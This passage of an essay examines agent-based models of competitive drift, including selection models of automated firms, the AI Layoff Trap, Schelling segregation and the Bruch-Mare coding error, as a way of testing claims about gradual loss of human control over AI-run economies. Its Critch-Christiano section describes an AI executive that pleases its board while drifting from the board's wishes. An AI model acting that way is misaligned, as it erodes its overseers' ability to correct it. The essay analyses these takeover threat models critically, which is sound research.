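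In the model, old laboratories close, and new ones copy the methods of laboratories that have published a lot, with small random changes. Over many generations, effort falls and the share of false findings rises. When laboratories also repeat one another's studies, the decline slows but does not stop, even though the original laboratory's penalty for a failed replication is far larger than its reward for a new finding.

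No laboratory in the model cheats or decides to be less careful. Each keeps the methods it inherited, apart from those small random changes, and the average method gets worse because careful laboratories leave fewer successors. This is a very pure form of competitive drift. It goes further than the segregation models, because Pancs and Vriend's agents choose the moves that produce the pattern, whereas this population changes without any laboratory trying to change anything.

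The laboratories in Smaldino and McElreath's model never reconsider their methods, so the model can hardly test whether different minds would change the outcome. A director with a passion for accuracy would appear only as a high value of e, which selection would remove. She could not persuade a journal to change what it publishes, or agree with rival directors to stop counting papers. Smaldino and McElreath offer evidence that the problem is real: the statistical power of studies in the behavioral sciences had not improved in sixty years, despite repeated warnings. The warnings were an attempt to change scientists one at a time, and the model would lead us to expect their failure. But statistical power would also have stayed low if scientists had never taken the warnings seriously.

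### A selection model of automated firms

The core of this argument fits into one equation. Let x be the share of an industry's capacity that belongs to automated firms. Suppose that human-run firms stay the same size and automated ones grow by a factor of 1 + s each period. The share in the next period is then

x′ = x(1 + s) / (1 + sx)

The denominator, 1 + sx, is the industry's new total size. By the same reasoning, the human-run share is (1 − x)/(1 + sx), so the ratio of automated to human-run capacity is multiplied by 1 + s every period.

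With an advantage of 5 percent (s = 0.05) and a starting share of 1 percent, the ratio starts at 1 to 99. It passes 1 to 1 in period 95, when 1.05ᵗ first exceeds 99. After 50 periods the share is still only about 10 percent, but by period 189 it has reached 99 percent. The human-run firms are the same size as before, but the industry around them has grown enormously.

Now let a government take a fraction τ of the automated firms' capacity each period, after they have grown. Their growth factor becomes (1 + s)(1 − τ), and they lose ground if this is below 1, which requires

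τ > s / (1 + s) = 0.05 / 1.05 ≈ 4.8 percent

Reversal is very slow near that threshold. Once automated firms hold half the industry, a 5 percent levy would take more than 1,800 periods to bring their share back to 1 percent, while a 10 percent levy would take 82.

What the government taxes also matters. The levy falls on all the capacity the automated firms have, not only on what they added that period. A tax at rate t on the growth alone would leave them with a factor of 1 + s(1 − t), which is above 1 for any rate below 100 percent. A 50 percent tax on growth only delays the halfway point from period 95 to period 187, even though its rate is ten times that of a 5 percent levy on capacity.

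Some of these conclusions come from the dynamics. A constant advantage leads to a takeover however small the advantage is, and a lower starting share only delays the takeover. The dynamics also determine the threshold for the levy, which few people would guess without doing the algebra. The same arithmetic would apply to AI developers that skip safety tests to release sooner, as in theorists' race games about AI development.

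The direction, however, depends on the assumption that s stays positive. If the advantage were 0.05 − 0.1x, perhaps because customers will pay more for human service as it becomes rare, automation would stop at half the industry. Deciding which version is right requires evidence about real firms. The equation also has no term for human control, so reading x as control lost requires the further assumption that owners of automated firms no longer direct them.

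There is one more assumption, and it is the one that makes the model agent-agnostic. An automated firm never changes its mind. Suppose instead that in each period a fraction m of automated capacity goes back to human managers. The automated share then settles at

x = [(1 − m)(1 + s) − 1] / s

If 1 percent of the automated share reverts each period, automation levels off at 79 percent of the industry. If more than 4.8 percent reverts, automation disappears, even without a levy. The original equation gives the same result whatever the firms are like because the firms in it make no decisions.

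### The AI Layoff Trap

In *The AI Layoff Trap* (March 2026), Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas model decisions explicitly. They ask why firms would automate so many jobs that they ruin their own customers, even if every firm could foresee this. They answer with game theory and algebra rather than a simulation.

In their basic model, N identical firms in one industry choose, once and at the same time, what share of their tasks to hand to AI. Each automated task saves the firm an amount g, the difference between the wage and the cost of the AI. It also costs the industry an amount ℓ in sales, because the worker who used to do it now has less to spend. Since the firms divide sales equally, the one that automates bears only ℓ/N of that loss, and its competitors bear the rest. Successive tasks get harder to automate, at a rate k. Unless the result falls outside the range from 0 to 1, the share of tasks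 that each firm automates is

(g − ℓ/N) / k

while the share that would give all the firms together the most profit is

(g − ℓ) / k

In one of the paper's illustrations, AI costs 30 percent of the wage, workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and displaced workers recover 30 percent of their lost pay. With the wage set to 1, g is 0.70 and ℓ is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. If there are seven firms and k is 1, each firm automates 65 percent of its tasks, though all would earn more if each automated 35 percent. By the same formulas, workers' income falls to about 55 percent of its original level, compared with about 76 percent if firms automated 35 percent. The firms' gain from automating is also about a quarter of what it would be at 35 percent.

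A firm's best choice does not depend on what its rivals do, because their choices don't appear in the formula, so foresight doesn't help. A firm that expects everyone else to hold back still does best by automating 65 percent, so every member of a voluntary agreement to hold back would have a reason to break it. Firms automate more as competition increases. A monopolist, who bears the whole loss in sales, would stop at 35 percent, while firms in a very crowded industry would go to 70.

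As with the levy in the selection model, the policy results depend on whether a measure changes what a firm gains by automating one more task. A universal basic income or a tax on profits doesn't change that gain, so the automation rate stays the same. Retraining and giving workers a share of profits both narrow the gap. A tax on each automated task closes it if the tax equals the loss that falls on rivals. In the example, that tax is 0.30 of a wage and lowers the automation rate from 65 to 35 percent. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas note that they judge each policy only by its effect on this problem, and that a country acting alone might drive automation abroad.

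Less of this comes from competition itself than the title suggests, because the result reverses if displaced workers end up in better-paid jobs. Layoffs then increase demand, but each firm captures only a fraction of the benefit, so competition makes firms automate too *little*. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider this unlikely, because workers who lost their jobs in the past have usually suffered large and lasting drops in pay. Still, whether firms automate too much or too little depends on how much displaced workers earn in their next jobs, and competition only amplifies the effect.

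Every firm in the model also maximizes profit. Suppose instead that one of the seven stops at 35 percent on principle. The other six stay at 65 percent, so the industry average falls to about 61 percent. In the terms of Critch's claim, this basic version has no recovery, and persuading any one firm to hold back makes a lasting difference. The holdout earns less than its rivals, by 0.06 of a wage for every job it started with. If less profitable firms gradually closed, as in the laboratory model, the holdout would eventually close too, but this game lasts for only one period. A story like the Production Web needs both restraint to reduce profits and a process that removes less profitable firms.

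Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their model is simple, with one industry, one period and identical firms. They argue that most of these simplifications make the problem look smaller than it is, though they accept that retraining workers would shrink it over time. They also say that layoffs have not yet reached the scale at which the effect would be visible, and describe their contribution as "identifying a structural vulnerability rather than diagnosing an active crisis." The model measures jobs, wages and profits. The owners stay in control of their firms throughout, but the firms end up earning less than they could have.

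### Two simulations of people and AI

In *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, Di Santi and Florida (2026) come closer to the subject of human control. They ask whether working with AI makes people more capable or merely dependent, and test their measures in NetLogo, a widely used program for agent-based models. One measure compares the performance of a person and an AI working together with the better of their two performances alone. If the person scores 0.70, the AI 0.80 and the pair 0.76, the pair does 5 percent worse than the AI alone. Another measure tracks how well people perform over time when the AI is removed.

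Di Santi and Florida assumed that the AI has a fixed level of reliability and that people's skills can decline with disuse. They then varied how heavily people relied on the AI and how fast their skills declined. The person and the AI together did not outperform the better of the two in any of the basic versions, even when skills did not decline at all. The pair outperformed the better partner only after Di Santi and Florida added a term that lets the person's remaining skill contribute to the joint result.

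The first finding is informative because one might have expected preserving people's skills to be enough. The second is close to an assumption, since cooperation was beneficial once the equations included a way for it to be. Di Santi and Florida call the simulation stylized, describe the cutoffs between their categories as heuristic, and warn against reading their dependency ratio as a literal share of the work. The model is relevant to whether people could take back control, since lost skills would make that harder. It has no competing firms, so it can't show that competition would cause the loss in the first place.

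*Do AI Agents Trump Human Agency?*, published in *Discover Artificial Intelligence*, also uses NetLogo, but none of its agents represents a human. According to its abstract, the four types of agent are cooperators, defectors, free riders and "super-reciprocators", which amplify cooperation. Cooperation lasted only when resources were plentiful enough, and crowded populations broke up into competing groups. An index of how far the agents' behavior converged stayed between 0.28 and 0.37 in all conditions.

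*When artificial agents begin to outperform us*, a blog post about the work, states that the space for human agency shrinks as artificial agents become better at alignment and optimization. The simulation could not have shown this, because it contains no human agency to measure. Instead, the post uses the agents' loss of individuality under stress as a metaphor for what optimization might do to human discretion, and calls the simulation a "structural analogue" of hiring software that filters out unusual candidates. The abstract is more careful, and cautions that the agents' complex patterns do not amount to intelligence or understanding. The two also describe the simulation differently, with 157,097 iterations in the abstract and 157,000 agents in the post.

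## The case that participants can change or reverse the outcome

The agents in most of the models above have few ways to respond to what happens to them. They cannot vote, strike or sign a contract. Some critics think the AI risk claim goes wrong here, because real participants have more options.

### Firms that do what their owners want

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised an early version of the objection in the comments on Critch's essay. In his usage, an AI system is aligned with its owners if it tries to do what they want. Christiano accepted that competition would make firms automate, trade with one another and reinvest most of their earnings. But he argued that a firm run by an AI aligned with its shareholders would do the same, and would then have great wealth to use as they wished. He asked Critch to name a decision in which such a firm acts against its shareholders'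 interests. He also asked why the AI systems that keep the Production Web's factories supplied with electricity would not work just as hard to secure food if they were aligned with people.

His question rests on the idea that competition selects for firms that produce, whatever they want the products for. Someone saving for their grandchildren and someone who likes to see a balance grow may save the same amount, and as long as both keep saving, neither gains an advantage over the other. So people could still decide how to use the proceeds even if automation reached 100 percent.

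Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree, and that competition can lower it one instruction at a time. In his example, a company's board at first meets regularly with its automated chief executive to correct its decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to act without waiting for them. The system may warn that its decisions will then fit the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to agree, and Critch points to antitrust law as one obstacle.

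Critch also warned against treating a nearly aligned system as perfectly aligned, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. This calculation assumes that small failures compound, but they may not if someone notices and corrects them. The two disagree partly about whether anyone would do so.

Christiano answered that a system that keeps its board content while moving further from what the board wants is a central example of misalignment. Some of the dispute is therefore about the word "aligned", since Critch calls the automated chief executive highly but imperfectly aligned and Christiano calls the same system misaligned. They also disagree about how much of a disadvantage it is for a firm to stay loyal to its owners. Critch agreed that supporting humans would be a very small disadvantage in the long run, but expected firms that ignored human values to gain a real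 advantage early on.

How quickly loyal firms lose ground depends on the size of that advantage. If they shrink by 0.1 percent per period relative to firms that ignore their owners, they take 693 periods to lose half their relative size. If the gap is 5 percent, they take 14 periods. Another commenter suspected that Christiano and Critch disagreed mainly about the check-ins, and that Christiano expected them to become much harder as AI systems improve, while Critch expected them to stay fairly easy but become too slow for a competitive firm. A reader's review of *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* questioned the competitive pressure itself, since large firms can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may turn against automation.

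Critch and Christiano also differ on whether aligned AI systems would help their owners cooperate. Christiano conceded that alignment does not automatically make a system good at bargaining. The AI Layoff Trap model supports Critch, since firms that serve their owners perfectly still fail to hold back on layoffs. However, the owners in that model lose only profits, not control.

Carl Shulman, another researcher in the thread, argued that governments would step in before things got that far. If their AI advisers were honest, the leaders of the major powers would learn that unregulated competition was about to kill them along with everyone else. These powers are few enough to bargain, and strong enough to make large sacrifices and still stay ahead of smaller rivals. Shulman added that this could change if AI let tiny firms or countries match the superpowers first. Critch still saw at least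 a 10 percent chance that a race to the bottom between two or more cultures would end in human extinction this century.

Christiano's own *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) describes a catastrophe that he considers similar to Critch's in many ways, and he does not think the danger is small. They disagree mainly about what to fix. Critch would have an additional researcher work on bargaining between AI-assisted companies and countries, while Christiano thinks these scenarios are dangerous precisely to the extent that the individual systems are misaligned.

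### Feedback that resists

Christiano and Critch mostly discussed what AI systems and company boards would do, while Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) considers what everyone else would do. Jedlička, who works at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticizes two accounts of gradual catastrophe: the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, and a scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption accumulate until society collapses. He argues that both include feedback that makes the risk worse but none that holds it back, and that they leave out conflict and collective action, so people only look on as society moves toward disaster.

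This claim is a little too sweeping when applied to Kulveit and colleagues, who count votes, strikes and disobedience among the things that keep institutions responsive today. Jedlička also acknowledges that they consider revolution but expect an AI-equipped security force to contain it. The disagreement is over how strong the resistance would be.

Jedlička describes several mechanisms that could redirect the process, but says he has not turned them into a systematic method for building scenarios. The rules below are one way to express each mechanism in an agent-based model.

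People act on what they believe is happening. If enough customers think a bank is failing, they withdraw their money and it fails. Similarly, Jedlička suggests, it matters less whether AI caused a round of layoffs than whether the public blames AI for it. A modeler could give each simulated person one number for the job losses that AI has caused nearby and another for the losses that the person attributes to AI. The second number would shift with the news and neighbors' opinions, and would determine how the person votes and what they buy. A forecast of disaster could then prevent the disaster by frightening people into action. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which reactions to expected AI become powerful enough to redirect its development, possibly before the expected technology exists.

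Mobilization turns such beliefs into organized action. The sociologist Mark Granovetter, whose work on thresholds Jedlička cites, offers a suitable rule for modeling it, in which each person joins a protest once the number of protesters reaches that person's threshold. Suppose 100 workers have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The first protests alone, the second joins because one person is already protesting, and eventually all 100 are protesting. If the worker whose threshold is 1 is replaced by one whose threshold is 2, the first worker protests and nobody follows. Replacing one worker while the structure stays the same shrinks the protest from 100 people to one, so this process fails the substitution test badly.

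Countermobilization adds a second group. Jedlička imagines "AI-loyalists", whose jobs or businesses depend on AI, organizing against people who have lost work or autonomy to it. In a threshold model, each loyalist would join once enough opponents were protesting, so a growing protest would also bring out its opposition. His historical examples of resistance include the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in England in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots against threshing machines in the 1830s. These cases are good evidence that people resist but weaker evidence that resistance works, since Jedlička notes that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived.

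Lock-in makes early choices hard to undo. Britain settled a conflict between railway gauges with an act of Parliament in 1846, and in the United States the Union's victory in the Civil War helped one gauge replace more than twenty. In an agent-based model, the corresponding rule makes a technology more valuable as more firms use it. Suppose software that acts without human approval is worth 5 points more than software that asks for it, and either kind is worth another 0.2 points for each percent of the industry using it. Firms will keep the version with human approval as long as more than 62.5 percent of the industry uses it, and below that level they will switch to the other version. A law that gets the industry above 62.5 percent early could therefore protect human approval even after the law lapses.

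Countries with different institutions may follow different paths. Jedlička thinks that the European Union's labor protections may soften the shock of job losses, and that China's Communist Party can control AI deployment more tightly than the United States, which relies largely on voluntary measures. A modeler would give each country's government its own rule for regulating AI, then vary how easily firms can move between countries. The countries can stay different indefinitely if firms cannot move, but strict countries may lose their firms to lax ones if firms can move freely.

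Reactance is psychologists' term for the urge to restore a freedom that seems threatened. People who feel that AI systems are watching or directing them may push back for that reason alone. Jedlička also describes the opposite response, in which people grow attached to AI companions and defend them. As AI takes over more decisions, reactance would generally make people less willing to delegate, while attachment would make them more willing.

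### When resistance loses its force

Defenders of the competitive view can accept that all of these mechanisms exist but reply that competition weakens them. A strike does not hurt a company that has replaced its workers. Voters can demand strict rules, but their country may then fall behind, as in version 1c of the Production Web. In that version, some people ask their governments to shut the companies down, but the governments find no way to do it short of civil war with the companies and everyone who depends on them. In a faster version, homeowners receive free cars and yachts to discourage them from supporting regulation.

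The selection model from the previous section shows how much this reply matters. There, automated capacity grows by an extra fraction s each period, and a fraction m of it returns to human managers. Suppose that public resistance drives these returns and increases with automation, so that m = rx, where x is the automated share of the industry and r is the strength of the resistance. The automated share then settles at

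x = s / (s + r(1 + s))

With s = 0.05 and r = 0.04, automation stops at 54 percent, and no single firm or government has to hold it there. More intense competition (s = 0.20) raises the level to 81 percent.

If resistance also depends on how much the industry still needs people, then m = rx(1 − x). Resistance grows at first, peaks when half the industry is automated, and then fades as strikes lose their force. With the same values as before, s = 0.05 and r = 0.04, automation reaches 100 percent. To hold it below that, r must exceed s/(1 + s), or about 4.8 percent. At r = 0.10, automation stops at 48 percent. The defenders' answer is therefore strong but not decisive, because enough resistance can stop the process before people lose their leverage.

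### Voting for helmets

Schelling's hockey example suggests a way to use that leverage in time. In his invented league of 20, everyone plays without a helmet and gets 0 points, when each would get 15 if everyone wore one. The players can vote for a helmet rule without changing their preferences. A fine of more than 4 points, which is what a player gains by taking the helmet off, will enforce the rule, and nobody pays it if everyone obeys.

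The vote also reveals differences between agents that don show up in the game alone. If 20 other players enjoyed playing without a helmet so much that it was worth more than 15 points to them, they too would all play bareheaded, and a substitution test would find no difference between the two groups. But the first group would vote for the helmet rule and the second would vote against it. A simulation in which agents can act only one at a time can therefore make their motives look irrelevant when they would matter a great deal in a vote.

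Critch's side could also count the helmet rule as a success, because it changes the structure. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch develop the RAAP concept (and is not the Gilbert who reran Schelling's model), commented as tkgilbert that an agent-agnostic explanation covers a market as a whole, including its regulations and whether unions exist. By that standard, a union is part of the structure even if workers' beliefs and courage created it. To keep the two views distinct, an experimenter can count a rule as structure if it exists at the start of a run, and as a result of the agents' decisions if they adopt it during the run.

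A helmet rule is easy to enforce in hockey because one league has authority over all the players, a bare head is easy to see, and a player who dislikes the rule has few other places to play. Companies, however, operate under many governments, and outsiders can't easily see how much control a firm's managers still have. Firms that tried to agree among themselves to automate less might also face the antitrust problem that Critch mentions.

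### Enclaves that stop growing

A process can also stop short of its extreme without anyone voting or protesting. *The Math of Segregation* (Hayes, 2013) describes a proof by Brandt, Immorlica, Kamath and Kleinberg about a version of Schelling's model in which households live around a ring. Each household considers itself and its w nearest neighbors on either side, and wants at least half of these 2w + 1 households to be its own color. At each step, two randomly chosen unhappy households of opposite colors swap places.

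The ring becomes segregated only locally. The typical length of a single-color block depends on w and grows no faster than w², regardless of the number of households. Blocks stay this short because w + 1 households of the same color in a row will never move. If w is 4, each household in a row of five sees at least five of its own color among nine. Such rows form early in both colors and stop each other from expanding. In one run with 120 households and w = 4, the number of blocks fell from 60 to 8, after which no household had a reason to move.

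This limit depends on the share of same-color neighbors that households demand. Barmpalias, Elwes and Lewis-Pye, whose work Hayes also describes, varied that share on the same kind of ring. When it is below about 35 percent, the random starting arrangement changes little. Between there and one-half, the blocks end up longer than they do at one-half, even though the households are more tolerant, because fewer of the immovable rows form to stop them. When households demand more than half, the two colors separate completely, each occupying half the ring. A small change in the agents' rule can therefore determine whether segregation stops partway or becomes complete.

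The equivalent in an economy might be a group of firms that keep human managers and trade mainly with one another, so none has to match the speed of automated rivals. The proof can only suggest that possibility, since it is about households on a ring. It does not support the idea that participants can reverse the outcome, because the blocks stop growing but never break up, and Hayes points out that the model cannot describe reintegration.

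### Observations that would separate the two views

Researchers could start by comparing similar firms that use the same AI systems, some with regular human review and some without. If the reviewed firms grow almost as fast, Christiano is right that keeping AI systems loyal does little to slow growth. If they steadily lose market share, that would support Critch's account, though researchers would still need to check whether the owners of the faster firms have lost control or can redirect the profits when they want to.

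A strike or law that restricts automation provides a test of the competitive view, which predicts that automation will return to its earlier path, either because the restricted firms find a way around the rule or because rivals elsewhere take their customers. If the restriction lasts for years while the firms remain free to move and face strong competitors, the participants have changed the outcome. A restriction that lasts only because the industry has no competitors would be little evidence for or against either view.

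An experimenter can let simulated agents propose and vote on binding agreements, then repeat the runs with agents who want different things. If some populations adopt a rule that preserves human control and the rule holds, the outcome depends on the agents. If no population does, even when most of its agents would prefer such a rule, the case for competitive drift becomes much stronger. The experimenter should also vary the AI systems, since the outcome in some simulated markets depends on which model is used.

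The most direct evidence would be how resistance changes as automation spreads, but it would arrive late. With r = 0.04 and 10 percent of the industry automated, 0.40 percent of automated capacity returns to human managers each period under one version of the resistance rule and 0.36 percent under the other. That difference would be hard to detect in real data. At 80 percent automation, the figures are 3.2 and 0.64 percent. A long quiet period would not count against Jedlička's prediction either, because he allows that gradual disempowerment could continue for years before sudden unrest interrupts it. To make the prediction testable, he would have to specify in advance the conditions under which he expects unrest.

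## Why social scientists doubt agent-based models

Either side of the argument about AI and competition can build a simulation that supports its view. In the selection model of automated firms, a small change to the rule for public resistance determines whether automation stops about halfway or takes over the whole industry, and nothing in the model shows which version is right. Many social scientists distrust agent-based models for reasons like this, and they developed their objections mostly on older subjects, including Schelling's checkerboard.

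### Many causes, one map

Schelling's model shows that fairly mild preferences are enough to segregate a city, but not that they segregated any particular city. Different mechanisms can produce the same overall pattern, which modelers call equifinality, so the pattern alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

A hypothetical city has two districts of 100 homes each, and its 100 black and 100 white households don't care about the race of their neighbors. Half of the black households apply for mortgages in the north district, where lenders turn down 60 percent of them. Those 30 households buy in the south district instead. The north ends up with 20 black households and the south with 80, and white households take the remaining homes. The index of dissimilarity is 0.6. In another city, households with preferences like those in Schelling's model could produce the same figure even if lenders turned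 nobody down. A law against discriminatory lending would integrate the first city but might have no effect on the second.

American cities had lenders like these, along with other causes of segregation. City Observatory, a website on urban policy, lists redlining (withholding mortgages from districts where black people lived), restrictive covenants (clauses in deeds that barred sales to black buyers), racial violence, and blockbusting, in which real estate agents frightened white owners into selling cheaply. Richard Rothstein's popular book *The Color of Law*, which an essay in Catalyst (2023) examines, is subtitled *A Forgotten History of How Our Government Segregated America*. In a Dartmouth thesis, Tsai objects that Schelling's model covers only segregation by private choice, and adds federal redlining under the National Housing Act of 1934 as a second mechanism.

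The research column in Naked Capitalism's *Why US Cities Are Segregated by Race* (2016) uses data on individual neighborhoods and finds that white residents' response to black arrivals contributed to segregation, in addition to discrimination and institutions. If that is correct, the notebook entry *The Schelling Model* goes too far in finding no link between the checkerboard and American segregation. The column also finds that much of the segregation had taken place by 1930. That date rules out redlining under the 1934 act as a cause of the earlier segregation, which a map of the final pattern could not do, but covenants and violence could still have contributed.

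Schelling noticed that every neighborhood in Chicago that was between 25 and 75 percent nonwhite in 1940 became entirely nonwhite within ten years. Tipping would produce that result, but so would blockbusting. The philosopher Eckhart Arnold (2014) points out in *What's wrong with social simulations?* that Schelling thought individual choice was probably less important than organized action and economic factors.

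Joshua Epstein, one of the creators of Sugarscape, accepts most of this objection. His motto is "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain it", meaning that an explanation of a social pattern must show how plausible agents could arrive at it in a reasonable time. But in *Remarks on the Foundations of Agent-Based Generative Social Science* (2005), he denies that growing a pattern is enough to explain it. His example is Artificial Anasazi, a simulation of a people who lived in an Arizona valley until about 1300. If the simulated households reached the real settlement pattern by stumbling around backward and blindfolded, nobody would accept that as an explanation.

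A model that generates the pattern is only a candidate explanation, as Epstein (1999) had already written in *Agent-Based Computational Models And Generative Social Science*. If several candidates generate the pattern equally well, researchers have to choose among them with other evidence, such as laboratory experiments on how people decide. The motto is also open to doubt, since a historian can explain a segregated suburb from deeds and police records without a simulation.

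### Rules that modelers make up

Critics of agent-based models complain that the agents' rules often come from the modeler's intuition. Schelling, for example, did not survey anyone before deciding that his households would require a third or a half of their neighbors to be like themselves.

Surveys can check the intuition behind Schelling's model. In the Detroit Area Study, interviewers showed people cards with three rows of five houses, with the respondent's own in the middle, and asked whether they would move into an attractive, affordable house there. *Neighborhood Choice and Neighborhood Change* (Bruch and Mare, 2006) reports that in 1976, about 71 percent of white respondents said they would move in if one of the fourteen neighbors was black, half if three were, 26 percent if five were, and 16 percent if eight were. By 1992, the last two figures had risen to more than 40 percent and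 about 28 percent.

A household that requires one-third of its neighbors to be from its own group would accept nine neighbors of the other group out of fourteen. Schelling's households were therefore far more tolerant than white residents of Detroit. His surprising finding that mild preferences are enough to produce segregation was hardly needed to explain segregation there. However, people may not act as they said they would in the survey, and a family that would not move into a neighborhood might still stay in one that was changing.

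Ingrid Gould Ellen's research, which Arnold cites, also casts doubt on the rule. Residents seem to respond more to what they expect a neighborhood to become than to its current makeup, and some white residents fear ending up in an all-black neighborhood. Arnold concludes that the model's basic assumption is false. Schelling had considered such expectations and thought they would make segregation worse, so the error may not affect the model's main result.

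Epstein's general reply, in *Why Model?* (2008), is that anyone who imagines how an epidemic or a war will unfold is using a model, usually one with hidden assumptions. When such people ask whether he can validate his model, he suggests answering, "Can you validate yours?" An explicit model at least lets others see the assumptions, change them and find out which ones matter. Arnold answers that people can state their assumptions without building a simulation, and that some causes don't fit into one. He doubts, for instance, that a mathematical model could explain why ordinary men obey orders to massacre people. Having to put a number on everything can also create false precision. Epstein is right that writing down an intuition makes it easier to criticize, but someone still has to test it.

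*Why Model?* assumes that a person writes the rules. The newer *Inverse Generative Social Science* (2023) starts with the pattern and has a program evolve rules that generate it. The modeler supplies only basic ingredients and the permitted ways of combining them. This could turn up rules nobody would have thought of. It could also make equifinality more obvious, because a search that finds one set of rules that produces segregation may well find many others.

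### Enough parameters to fit anything

A modeler can often make a simulation match the data by adjusting numbers that nobody has measured. Capital as Power's *Agent-Based Models and the Ghost in the Machine* (2019) warns that a completely wrong model can still give results consistent with observations.

The selection model illustrates the problem with only two such numbers. Suppose a researcher finds that automation has leveled off at 54 percent of an industry. If resistance grows in proportion to automation, a competitive advantage of s = 0.05 with a resistance strength of r = 0.04 fits this finding exactly as well as s = 0.20 with r = 0.14. Every pair for which r(1 + s)/s equals 0.84 gives the same level. The researcher can't tell by calibrating the model to that one figure whether competition and resistance are both weak or both strong.

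A second observation, from the early years, would distinguish the two cases, because while automation is rare its share doubles about every 14 periods if s is 0.05 and about every 4 if s is 0.20. A demanding test therefore requires a model to match several patterns at once. Epstein cites Robert Axtell's model of American firms, which had to reproduce the distribution of firm sizes, the distribution of growth rates, and the rate at which growth becomes less variable as firms get bigger. Axtell knew of no other theory that did all three.

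Agent-based models sometimes fail to match the evidence, which suggests that they can't be made to fit anything. Epstein and his colleagues built Artificial Anasazi on a detailed reconstruction of the valley's water, soil and potential maize harvests. The simulated population rose and fell at about the right times and dropped steeply around 1300. But it was generally too large, and some households always remained, whereas the real inhabitants all left. Epstein infers that the valley could still have fed some of them, so institutions or culture probably played a part in their departure. This interpretation depends on the harvest estimates being accurate, but the failure gave archaeologists something specific to investigate.

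Arnold cites a survey by Heath, Hill and Ciarallo of 279 articles with agent-based models from 1998 to 2008. They distinguished two kinds of validation: checking whether a model's mechanisms resemble those in the real system, and checking whether its results match real results. In 65 percent of the articles, the researchers had not completed both. Arnold calls this figure alarming because a realistic mechanism may still give wrong results, and a false mechanism may give correct ones.

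Economists have been especially hard to win over. Economist Writing Every Day's *Why Agent-Based Modeling Never Happened in Economics* (2022) says that these models don't always give tidy predictions, while economists expect a clear path from a model to the data. But it says this difference in philosophy probably isn't the main reason the method failed to catch on.

### Smooth preferences and a coding error

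A result that fits the data may still be an artifact of the program. A dispute over Schelling's own model shows how researchers can publish such a mistake and how others can find it.

Schelling's households recognize only two kinds of neighborhood, acceptable and unacceptable. Bruch and Mare asked what would happen if households noticed finer differences and liked a neighborhood a little more with each additional neighbor of their own group. They simulated a city of 250,000 homes, 15 percent of them vacant, with equal numbers of black and white households evenly mixed at the start. At each step, one randomly chosen household compares its home with all the vacancies, judging each by the 24 homes around it. It chooses home j with probability

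P(j) = exp(βF(xⱼ)) / Σₖ exp(βF(xₖ))

Here xⱼ is the share of neighbors from the household's own group, F converts that share into a score, and β is the weight of the score relative to chance. The household picks at random when β is 0 and nearly always picks the home with the best score when β is very large. For a threshold preference, F is 1 when xⱼ is at least one half and 0 otherwise. For a smooth preference, F equals xⱼ.

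After a million steps, threshold preferences produced high segregation, while smooth ones left the index of dissimilarity at about 0.1. Bruch and Mare attributed the difference to a cascade. When a white household moves into a black neighborhood by chance, the neighborhood becomes slightly more attractive to other white households with smooth preferences, so another may follow. Households with a threshold don't respond to the change. Bruch and Mare concluded in their article, which won three prizes, that racial preferences alone might not explain the segregation of American cities, because the answers in Detroit looked smooth.

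Van de Rijt, Siegel and Macy (2008), in *Neighborhood Chance and Neighborhood Change*, could not reproduce this. They wrote the program twice, using different programmers and languages, and the two versions agreed with each other but not with the original. Bruch and Mare had reported little segregation under smooth preferences for values of β from 5 to 55. In the new programs, smooth preferences prevented segregation only when β was about 1, where chance has a large influence. With that value and a threshold preference, a household facing equal numbers of good and bad vacancies picks a bad one 27 percent of the time, which Bruch and Mare had described as a small probability.

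Van de Rijt and colleagues then checked the result with algebra, in a city reduced to two neighborhoods. If m is the share of black households in the first neighborhood, and 1 − m the share of white households there, the share in the next period is

m′ = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(2m − 1)))

Suppose m starts at 0.60. If β is 1, m falls to 0.55 and continues toward 0.50, which is perfect integration. If β is 3, m rises to 0.65, then to 0.71, and settles at 0.93, which corresponds to an index of dissimilarity of 0.86. Chance moves undo any segregation when β is below 2, and preferences reinforce it when β is above 2.

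Mare acknowledged the error to them. In their published reply, *Preferences and Pathways to Segregation*, Bruch and Mare (2008) wrote that they had found a mistake in their code while preparing it for release. They withdrew the claim that smooth preferences prevent segregation at higher values of β, and accepted that realistic preferences can produce a lot of segregation.

Some of Bruch and Mare's argument survived. The cascade toward integration does occur when preferences are weak, and van de Rijt and colleagues called it a significant discovery. When β is below about 5, thresholds produce more segregation than smooth preferences do. Van de Rijt and colleagues had also reported that strong smooth preferences segregate a city more than strong thresholds do. Bruch and Mare replied that their critics had stopped the simulations too early. In longer runs with β = 55, segregation reached its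 maximum at about 3 million steps in the city with smooth preferences, and the city with thresholds was steadily catching up.

The two teams also disagreed about people who want diversity. Van de Rijt and colleagues had households score an evenly mixed neighborhood 1, a neighborhood with none of their own group 0, and one with only their own group ¼. The score changed gradually between these points. When β was high, these households segregated even though they all preferred a mixture. Bruch and Mare objected that the score peaks so sharply at one-half that a single newcomer noticeably lowers a perfect neighborhood's score, and that it favors a household's own group on either side of the peak. Van de Rijt and colleagues had already noted that the segregation disappears as the ¼ shrinks toward 0.

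Black respondents in Detroit were much more flexible, and at least 85 percent would live in neighborhoods anywhere from 29 to 86 percent white. When Bruch and Mare gave both groups those preferences, the segregation index stayed at about 0.1, while giving both groups the preferences of white respondents produced very high segregation. In Pancs and Vriend's model, a city can segregate even when everyone wants an exact half-and-half mix, but that result may not hold when people accept a wide range of neighborhoods.

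The episode is mixed evidence about the method. A faulty result passed peer review and won prizes, but other researchers could correct it because the model was explicit enough to rebuild. Bruch and Mare had also shared their code on request, which is less common than it should be. In the survey by Heath, Hill and Ciarallo, only 44 of the 279 articles included information on how to access or replicate the model.

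### Worlds that could be real

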